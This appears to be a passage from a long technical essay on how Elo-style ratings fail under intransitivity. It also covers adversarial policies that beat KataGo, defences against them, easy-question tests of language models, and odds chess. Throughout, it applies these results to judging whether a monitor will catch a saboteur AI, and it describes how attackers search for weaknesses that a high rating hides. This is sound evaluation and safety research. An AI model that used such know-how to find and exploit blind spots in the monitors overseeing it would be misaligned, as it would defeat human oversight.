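At most one of the disc games can be transitive. In a transitive disc game, all the points lie on one side of a line through the origin, so some linear combination of u and v is positive for every player. If two of the games were transitive, their positive combinations would have to be orthogonal, but the dot product of two positive vectors is always positive.

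When the largest disc game is transitive, its two numbers can be read as each player's strength s and consistency v, and player i beats player j with probability σ(v_i v_j (s_i − s_j)). A more consistent player beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones more reliably. In the three-player game, strengths of 2, 1.2 and 0 with consistencies of 0.1, 2.5 and 1 give the correct probabilities: player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the strongest but has low consistency, so both of their matchups are close.

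### Do the extra numbers predict better?

That success proves little, since one disc game can fit almost any table of three players. A close fit to the Go programs is hard to interpret for the same reason. Balduzzi and colleagues' own extension, mElo, adds at least two numbers to each Elo rating. It predicted the right favourite in all three pairings of the cycle, but it used 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, and these were apparently the same pairings used to fit it.

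Bertrand and colleagues ran a stricter test by hiding 20% of the pairings and predicting them from the rest. In a purely cyclic disc game, Elo's forecasts were typically off by 28 percentage points, while the disc decomposition was almost exact. In an even mixture of an Elo game and a cyclic game, the typical error was 19 points with Elo, 18 with a single disc game, and 5 with two. Among games played by computer programs, the gains were largest for those with many cycles, such as Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and Blotto (in which players divide troops among battlefields). Extra disc games did not improve the forecasts for Connect Four, and the researchers could not explain why.

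They also analysed human games. Among strong players on the chess site Lichess, the largest disc game was transitive once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

Tang and colleagues found less support for using extra numbers. They first tested whether Elo's model was true of eight datasets, including online chess and Go, professional tennis and Chatbot Arena. The usual version of their test fits one set of ratings to part of the games and another set to the rest, then checks whether the first set helps to predict the remaining games when added to the second. If Elo's model is true, the first set should add nothing. The test rejected the model for all eight datasets. With so many games, however, a test can detect departures too small to matter to a forecaster.

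They then had each method predict every game from the games before it. On most of the datasets, Elo or another method with one main rating per player did best. Their loss measure is lower for better predictions, and calling every game a coin flip scores 0.693. On StarCraft, Elo scored 0.571, a version with several numbers per player scored 0.583, and using only each pair's past results scored 0.675. The methods that can represent cycles did best only in Hearthstone, a card game. That dataset had 27 types of deck and an average of more than 4,600 games for each.

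The two sets of results are compatible. Bertrand and colleagues' largest gains came from nearly complete tables of winning chances, whereas most of Tang and colleagues' players had met few of the others and had played each of them only a few times. Each extra number has to be estimated from results, and when there are few results, the estimation errors can outweigh the accuracy it adds. In Chatbot Arena, 129 language models had an average of about 23,000 comparisons each, and Elo still did very slightly better, with a loss of 0.6607 against 0.6611. A model with false assumptions can therefore give the best available forecast, so models have to be compared on results that were not used to fit them.

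### Why settled ratings are no reassurance

Elo ratings can stop drifting even when skill does not work as Elo assumes, so convergence is no evidence that the model is valid. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that, as long as the pool does not split into groups that never meet, there is exactly one set of ratings, up to an added constant, at which the expected change from the next game is zero. This holds even for games full of cycles, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

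Where the ratings settle depends on who plays whom. If the log-odds add up, every schedule that connects the players leads to the same ratings in the long run. If they don't, different schedules can lead to different ratings. The three-player game shows how different:

| Pairs that play | Player 1's final rating minus player 2's |
|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | +35 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | −477 |
| All three, equally often | −77 |

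The players' abilities are the same in every row. In the first two rows, the ratings also reproduce every observed result, because two matches among three players can never contradict each other. Only the missing match would reveal the problem. Many online games make the problem worse by pairing players with similar ratings, so the schedule changes as the ratings do. Hamilton and colleagues note that the ratings may then never settle.

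### Adding copies of a player

A pool can also change when someone enters several versions of the same system. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example with three agents. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each in the pool, the Elo fit gives A a 78% chance against C, which is already too low. With ten copies of B, the forecast falls to 63%.

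Each copy of B adds evidence that A is slightly better than B and that B is slightly better than C. Those results outweigh the one-sided match between A and C. As the number of copies grows, the forecast approaches 57%, the value implied by the games against B alone.

Adding copies of a player can also change the ranking. If a second scissors player joins rock-paper-scissors, rock ranks first because it now has two opponents it always beats. This matters for AI leaderboards, which often include several similar models from one developer. If log-odds added up exactly, including these models would not distort the ranking.

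### Do games become more transitive near the top?

Forecasts about superhuman agents would be more reliable if cycles were mainly a problem for weaker players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games of skill follow this pattern. They picture each game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top, where few styles of play can compete.

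"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games like Go and StarCraft contain enormously long cycles. Suppose each player can use their moves to send n bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. We can then design about 2ⁿ strategies that each encode an identity number in their opening moves, read the opponent's number, and look up in a shared table whether to win or lose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one cycle through all the strategies. For Go, n is at least 1,000. For noughts and crosses, n is 5.58, which is enough for 47 such strategies. Nobody would play this way, and the proof doesn't show how common cycles are among strategies that try to win.

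Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games, mostly with about 1,000 computer players each. They varied how far the programs searched and what random choices they made, and included some that tried to lose. To measure width, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies that no single strategy in the pool can beat on average. The strategies in that mixture form the first cluster. Removing them and repeating the process gives the second cluster, and so on. In the real games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and small near the top, but in Blotto, which game theorists devised for study, they kept growing as skill increased.

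The sampling limits how much this can show. Noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, so even 1,000 players are a tiny sample. Most of the players came from two search methods, and a program that searches further usually beats the same program searching less. The sample could have missed strong players with very different weaknesses.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) found the same shape in over a billion games between people, with the most cycles at Elo ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But the chess study compared rating bands rather than individual players, and averaging over everyone in a band hides individual styles. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used Elo's own prediction. Three such predictions can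 never form a cycle, so the results may look more transitive where games are scarce, as they are at the highest ratings.

The thesis is plausible for typical opponents, but it fits less well with later attacks in which otherwise weak programs beat superhuman Go programs. Even if cycles did vanish among the strongest players, their log-odds would not have to add up. The log-odds in the three-player game don't, even though it has no cycles.

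### What the alternatives can forecast

Several methods avoid some of Elo's faults, but most do so by giving up the forecast of a particular match.

| Method | What it produces | What it can forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | One rating per player | The expected score in any pairing |
| mElo or disc decomposition | Several numbers per player | The expected score in any pairing, if there are enough results |
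| Nash averaging | A score against the hardest mixture of opponents or tasks | The average result against that mixture |
| α-Rank | A weight for each agent | Which agents would last under repeated selection |
| Voting rules | A ranking, sometimes with weights | An order of finish |

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which is based on an imagined game where two people each choose a player from the pool to compete for them. Each player's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mixture of choices. Adding copies of a player doesn't change the ratings, because the copies share the original's weight. When the pool contains tasks as well as agents, one person chooses agents and the other chooses tasks to make the agents look bad. Lanctot and colleagues applied this method to eight programs on 54 Atari video games and found that all the weight on games fell on just four.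 After they added a human and a random player, the weight again fell on four games, only one of which was in the first set. Concentrating on the hardest tasks could suit a cautious safety evaluation, but the resulting ranking uses less than 10% of the data.

α-Rank imagines a population that keeps switching to strategies that do better against the current ones, and ranks each strategy by how much of the time the population spends on it. It can handle cycles and games with many players, but it needs reliable results. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games are enough. Suppose ten agents play in pairs for payoffs from −1 to 1, and the payoffs being compared always differ by at least 0.1. Their formula then asks for about 7,200 games per pairing to get the ranking right with 95% confidence. Halving the smallest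 difference quadruples that number. The formula is a guarantee for the worst case, so fewer games may do in practice.

Voting rules treat each game or task as a voter who ranks the agents. Some, including maximal lotteries, are unaffected by copies. Lanctot and colleagues tested voting rules on the results of nearly 53,000 players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. They ranked the players using about 28,000 games and predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by their head-to-head records, made fewer errors than Elo, while the Borda count, which awards points for each place, made more. Elo was designed for two players, so they had to count each Diplomacy game as 21 two-player matches.

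More recent work has extended the equilibrium approach. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) introduces a rating that works for any number of players and does not change when copies are added, and *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) develops similar ratings for language models. These ratings are useful for deciding which system is best overall, but to claim that a monitor will catch a particular AI, we need a probability for that pairing, which only the first two rows of the table provide.

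### A diagnostic routine

An evaluator with a table of results can check whether one number is enough before relying on it.

1. **Hold out whole pairings.** Remove all the games between some pairs of players, perhaps 20% of the pairs, and fit the ratings to the rest. Removing random games is too easy a test, because other games between the same two players stay in the data. The remaining pairings must still connect the whole pool.

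2. **Compare predicted and observed scores.** If a forecast is 50% and the held-out pair played 100 games without draws, chance alone gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, to which the evaluator should add the uncertainty in the ratings. In the three-player game, holding out the match between players 1 and 3 produces a forecast of 96% against a true 55%. Twenty games would usually be enough to expose an error that large.

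3. **Try a richer model on the same pairings.** If two or more numbers per player clearly predict the held-out scores better, one rating is leaving out something that matters. If they don't, the simpler model is the better choice, even when a statistical test rejects it.

4. **Count the cycles.** Sanjaya and colleagues' method is to make a table M with a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal of M × M × M then gives the number of three-player cycles through each player. Adding up the diagonal and dividing by three gives the total. Some cycles will be noise, especially in games with a lot of luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, warn that a few thousand interactions are far too few for reliable conclusions in such games, and had each pair of language models play 20,000 hands of poker. A fair benchmark is the number of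 cycles in games simulated from the fitted ratings, with the same number of games per pair.

5. **Change the pool and refit.** Merge near-identical systems, or give every pairing equal weight, and see whether the ratings move by more than their error ranges. If they do, the ratings depend on who happened to play whom.

It is best to check individual pairings as well as overall summaries. Hamilton and colleagues propose a measure that compares the additive and non-additive parts of the log-odds, and call a game predominantly transitive if the result is below 1. The three-player game scores 0.77, so it counts as predominantly transitive, yet Elo predicts the wrong favourite. If a safety claim depends on one pairing, such as a monitor against the strongest available saboteur, that pairing should be among those held out for testing.

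## Looking for opponents and cases that a high rating hides

Holding out a pairing tests a forecast only for opponents already in the pool. A saboteur who has studied a monitor may behave unlike any of them. A rating also sums up results against the whole pool, so one disastrous pairing barely changes it.

Suppose a program scores 75% against each of 99 opponents with equal ratings, which puts it 191 points above them. A hundredth opponent with the same rating then joins and beats the program every time. The program's average falls to 74.25% and its lead to 184 points. That seven-point drop is smaller than most error ranges, and the new rating still implies a 74% chance of beating the hundredth opponent, although the program loses every game against it.

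### Exploitability

A fixed player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would score against that player than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play means choosing each move at random with equal probability, which holds every opponent to an expected score of 0.5. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an expected score of 0.625, so the player's exploitability is 0.125.

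The table compares how three players do against a pool of three opponents, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors.

| Player | Average score against the pool | Score against the worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Always rock | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

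All three would get the same rating, because their average performance is the same. They differ only in the worst case.

Nobody can calculate the best reply to a Go program, since the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers instead train a second program, called an adversary, to beat the first, and count how often it wins. The best possible opponent would win at least as often, so the adversary's win rate is a lower limit on the first program's exploitability.

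### How a weak player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and the researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with a little over 128.

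The adversary started as a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It would have learned little from losing every game, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version, and later to one with more search. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

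The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained on. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost every game.

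The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got a different adversary. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. With a million visits, KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games. With ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, it lost 72% of 50 (95% range roughly 58% to 83%).

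In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In a typical game, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. The network seems to misjudge the ring shape itself. When the researchers changed one or two stones to break a ring, without changing who was ahead or what the best move was, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently.

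KataGo's own estimates gave almost no warning. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before losing the ring, so an evaluator who relied on the program's confidence to detect trouble would have noticed too late.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

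### What the ratings would have predicted

In the Elo model, a score of 97.3% means a lead of 623 points. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4500 with only 512 visits, when the top human was rated 3845. If ratings were transitive, the adversary would be rated at least 5100, and the top human would score less than one point in 1,500 games against it.

A novice on the research team beat the adversary. After more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, the adversary had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In those games it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which may have lost it some wins, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. So the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. On the spinning-top picture, such cycles should be rare among the strongest players, but this one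 includes KataGo, one of the strongest, even though the adversary itself is weak.

No earlier opponent had revealed the problem, though professionals and amateurs had practised with KataGo for years. KataGo's rating was a reasonable summary of those games. The rating also depended on transitivity, because the researchers estimated it through a chain of other programs, beginning with one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

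### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched with just 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits. An adversary from Tseng and colleagues then won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added positions from that attack too, and by May 2024 its success rate had dropped to 3%. Another adversary, trained further from an existing one, won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version. Its extra training used only 0.7% as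 much compute as training that version of KataGo.

One of the adversaries found a new attack that didn't involve rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well with more search.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With moderate search, the final version of KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against. But after training once more, the attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence made KataGo somewhat harder to exploit but lowered its rating at ordinary Go by about 107 points.

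The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss that a large group forms a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained one from scratch until it played at about the level of the best humans, but it had the same weakness. It became more vulnerable to the original adversary even as its play improved during training.

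| Version attacked | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
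| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first two rows is for the same attack that Wang and colleagues put at 14%; it is lower because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's own training compute. Most of the 467% for the transformer is compute used to train the original adversary, and the transformer had little training, so the figure overstates how well it resisted attack. The extra training needed to beat it took 73% as much compute as the transformer's own training.

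These results stop at May 2024. KataGo had just begun releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, so their results don't show how exploitable the 2025 and 2026 versions are.

It is also unclear how far the results apply outside Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be one of the easier places to build a robust system, since the programs are far better than people and an attacker can only place stones or pass. They suspect that self-play training causes the vulnerability, because playing only copies of itself does little to make a program explore strange positions. Other methods, such as training against a varied population of opponents, might do better.

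### Stating a claim as a cost

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but not unbeatable. More search also helped. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it chose a correct move in eight of them. Adversaries can adapt by setting deeper traps, and in some positions even a billion visits were not enough. Still, Wang and colleagues think that much more training against such attacks could make them require too many resources to carry out.

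A developer could therefore claim that beating a system would take a certain amount of compute, without claiming that it is impossible. Tseng and colleagues define this amount as the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than its target. For a share of 50%, it can never exceed the target's own training compute, because an equally good copy would win half the games. An attacker who steals the network gets that copy without any training.

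Experiments can only put an upper bound on the compute an attacker needs. The May 2024 version, playing at 65,536 visits, lost 56% of games to an adversary that had used 9% as much compute, so winning half the games takes at most 9%. A better method might need only 1%. A safety claim requires a lower bound, which no experiment in either study provides.

The compute an attacker needs also depends on what they already know. Pelrine needed no training compute once he had seen the adversary's games. An estimate for an attacker starting from nothing no longer applies once someone publishes the trick.

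### Easy questions that language models sometimes fail

A language model answering questions has no opponent, but its average score can hide weak spots in much the same way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of elementary tasks that Google researchers released on 24 November 2026. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

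The test has 544 prompts in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. For the strictest score, a model had to answer correctly and consistently, both on repeated attempts at a question and on its variations.

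The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the lenient score, which requires only one success in several tries, so they could do every kind of task, but not every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

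Part of the drop from about 97% to 86% would occur even if errors fell at random, because a model that gets 97% of answers right would then get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer also helped much less there than on text. A user who mainly needs a model to read pictures can therefore expect more errors than the average user.

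The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions, where they probably do better. They aren't worst-case scores either, because nobody searched for the questions that are hardest for each tested model, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. Someone who wanted a model to fail could find out which family of questions it gets wrong and ask only questions from that family.

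### How to search

Attacks that take little effort are worth trying first. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random, apparently because the network passed too early. Evaluators can also pay outsiders to look for failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google offered $50,000 in prizes in a three-week public contest to find tasks that leading models still fail.

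If those turn up little, the next step is to train or instruct an attacker against the exact system, with a copy it can test without limit. Judging by the Go studies, it helps to start more than once, from different points. The adversary that discovered the two-stone trick started from an early attacker that did not yet rely on rings, while one that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps. It also helps to block each weakness and search again, since the ring attack appeared only after the researchers had dealt with passing.

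Every success then needs checking, because attackers also exploit flaws in the test. While training one adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it dragged games out to the move limit, where the software scored the unfinished position. This happened in 59% of games until the researchers counted such games as losses. Questions can be faulty too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the older benchmarks it examined, the majority of apparent model errors came from wrong answer keys or bad questions. Even without the faulty items, almost every model made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

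In a game, results against other players can also separate an exploit from ordinary strength. If the adversary beats the target but loses to a third player that the target beats, it has found a weakness in the target. If it beats everyone, it is a better player, and the ordinary rating will show that.

### What a failed search shows

Attackers can fail to find a weakness that exists. Tseng and colleagues came close to finding no effective attack on the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of training. One new adversary reached an 81% win rate against it at 512 visits, then stalled, and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A second stalled in the same way and won 5%. But a third won 42% of games against the same version at 65,536 visits, so the first two attempts did not show that the defence worked with enough search.

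An evaluator also can't conclude from a flat training curve that an attack has reached its limit. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and then suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo even when KataGo used heavy search. The two stalled adversaries might have done the same with more training, or might never have improved.

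A failed search therefore shows only that these attackers found no weakness with the access, compute and starting points they had. It is stronger evidence of robustness if the same method has succeeded elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' method eventually found a way to beat every version of KataGo that the two teams attacked, so if a new version withstood it for as long, that would be some evidence that the new version is more robust. A developer testing a monitor can first test the attackers on an older monitor with a known flaw. If they miss that flaw, their failure against the new monitor is very little evidence that it is robust.

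## Checking that the forecast holds when conditions change

Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with a new kind of opponent, without changing the game. A forecast can also fail when the task changes and the players stay the same. Odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces, is a good test because people published forecasts about it before anyone had built a strong engine for it.

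### A forecast from the price of a pawn

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, uses chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and counts a pawn as about 200 rating points. It estimates that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns, which would put AlphaZero at 1700 instead, but the grandmaster's expected score would still be 99%.

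The rating value of a pawn comes from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. Chess for All Ages (2013) explains that a player rated 200 points higher who loses a pawn for nothing in the middlegame has an even chance. *The Evaluation of Material Imbalances* (Kaufman, 1999) derives such equivalences from nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300. Kaufman left out positions with fewer than three pawns gone, which removed most openings. The forecast applies this value, drawn from human middlegames, to an engine that is nine pawns down from the first move.

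The effect of a missing knight also depends on how strong the players are. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that playing without a knight lowers a player's effective rating by about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an International Master, the title below grandmaster, but by perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who soon lose pieces anyway. Adjusting for this would have raised the grandmaster's forecast chance of winning even further.

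### titotal against Stockfish

titotal, whose own rating is about 1100, tested the idea against Stockfish 14 at full strength on Lichess. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gave titotal one chance in 1.3 million. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win.

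The winning method was to trade pieces. At queen odds, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count was 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with. A rook usually does little until late in the game, so without one Stockfish could play the opening almost as normal.

titotal concluded that enough extra resources can beat far greater skill, and that people might have such an advantage over a rogue AI that they caught early. The post concedes that chess can't tell us how large the advantage would have to be.

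Several readers of titotal's post thought little could be learned from the experiment, even about chess. Stockfish assumes its opponent will find the best replies, so in a lost position it may choose the move that delays defeat longest over one that sets a trap. These readers predicted that an engine trained to exploit weaker players would do much better. One pointed out that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com while deliberately giving away his queen in every game.

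### Building an engine for the handicap

Volunteers adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by AlphaZero's method, to play games that it starts with pieces missing. At first they relied on a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume its opponent is weaker. This worked when the engine started without a knight, but it played worse when more pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to evaluate positions as if missing bishops were still there.

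The volunteers then trained networks on odds games in which a Leela network played a piece down against a network that imitates people. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned odds play for one colour and human replies for the other. According to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, each new network started from one that already played well and trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games. AlphaZero had trained on 44 million, so specialising took about 1% as many games, or fewer.

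In February 2025 they also changed the search. AlphaZero's search visits promising moves more often, for both sides. The longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best reply, until every trap looks refuted. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) limits this on the opponent's turns to a fixed number of visits. After that, the search picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to the visits each reply has already received. If the one reply that avoids a trap got three of the first ten visits, the search keeps giving the opponent a 30% chance of finding it. The search works as usual on the engine's own turns.

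Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining 20,000 positions instead of 800 made the engine worse at queen odds, although it would make the same engine stronger in normal chess. Anyone who used normal ratings to choose between those two settings would have picked the wrong one for queen odds. Joshi reports that the new search also gained the bots about 150 points against people online.

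Some of the improvement comes from exploiting human weaknesses. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows the bot steering into pawn structures that people rarely see and retreating a knight to avoid a trade, a move that an equally strong engine would probably punish. But Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that avoiding trades is right against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He expects the odds bots to do better than normal engines when giving odds to traditional engines too, though by a smaller margin than against people.

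### The record so far

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports early results at knight odds for a standard engine, Komodo Dragon, and for Leela's first specialised network. Komodo Dragon had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters, or 33% of the points. Leela scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, or 83%, against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player and 10 extra seconds per move. However, Leela's score comes from a single opponent in an unofficial match.

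On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met in Jerusalem to play the bot in slower games, mostly at rook odds. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with cash prizes for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating with FIDE, the international chess federation, was 2166. The bot's performance rating, which is the rating that best matches its score against those opponents, was 2321. In blitz, with three minutes plus two seconds per move, the same bot had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909.

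In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat another of the bots, which gave up its queen in return for a knight, over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman added a second per move to the three-minute time limit. Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz, then won the prize by 20 to 14. The next best score was a 25 to 32 loss.

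The table compares these results with the Forum post's method, which subtracts 200 points from 3500 for each pawn's worth of missing material. Kaufman made the estimates.

| Engine's handicap | Forecast | Slow chess | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2900 | about 2600 (estimate) | about 3050 (one opponent) |
| Rook | 2500 | 2321 | 2909 |
| Queen for knight | 2300 | no result | 2614 |
| Queen | 1700 | no result | about 2350 (estimate, March 2025) |

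In blitz, the forecast underestimated the bot's strength at every handicap, by about 650 points at queen odds. A grandmaster rated 2500 could expect to score about 70% against the queenless bot, rather than the 99% implied by the forecast. In one-minute games, even the best players usually lose to it. In the forum thread that began with the Benjamin match, Kaufman counted 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses for the queenless bot against players rated over 3000 on Lichess's one-minute scale.

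The forecast has held up better in slow chess. It even overrated the bot at knight and rook odds. Nobody has reported a serious slow match at queen odds, but if slow play lowers the bot's performance by about 500 points there too, to about 1850, the grandmaster would still win nearly every game. The Forum post didn't specify a time limit, so its forecast is probably right for slow chess and wrong for blitz.

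titotal's result needs the same kind of qualification. It still stands for Stockfish. But Kaufman estimated that breaking even with the queenless Leela bot in five-minute games takes a Lichess blitz rating of 2550, and titotal's was 1200. The Elo formula would give titotal about one point in 2,400 games, instead of nine in ten. The formula is unreliable at such a large gap, and titotal would do better with more time, but the bot is clearly a very different opponent.

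### How much is thinking time worth?

The bot's rook-odds performances in blitz and slow chess differ by 588 points, which Leela Chess Zero rounds to 600. The bot moved at blitz speed in both, so almost all the extra time in slow chess went to its human opponents. Extra time helps a player who is a rook ahead, because that player mainly needs to avoid mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat the bot at rook odds with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

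The figure of 600 is rough, since chance variation in 31 slow games and 59 blitz games gives it a 95% range of about 450 to 730 points. That range includes the usual estimate of about 500 for chess without odds, so the results don't show that odds increase the effect of time.

The opponents were also different. Twelve of the 17 players who faced rook odds in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the field was underrated by 100 points on average, the bot really performed at 2421 and the gap shrinks to 488 points. The bot also tends to perform better against stronger players, partly because it allows early draws by repetition that weaker players accept. Against the titled players alone it performed at 2417, which would make the gap 492 points. The clock clearly matters, but we can't tell from these games whether it accounts for 500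 points or 600.

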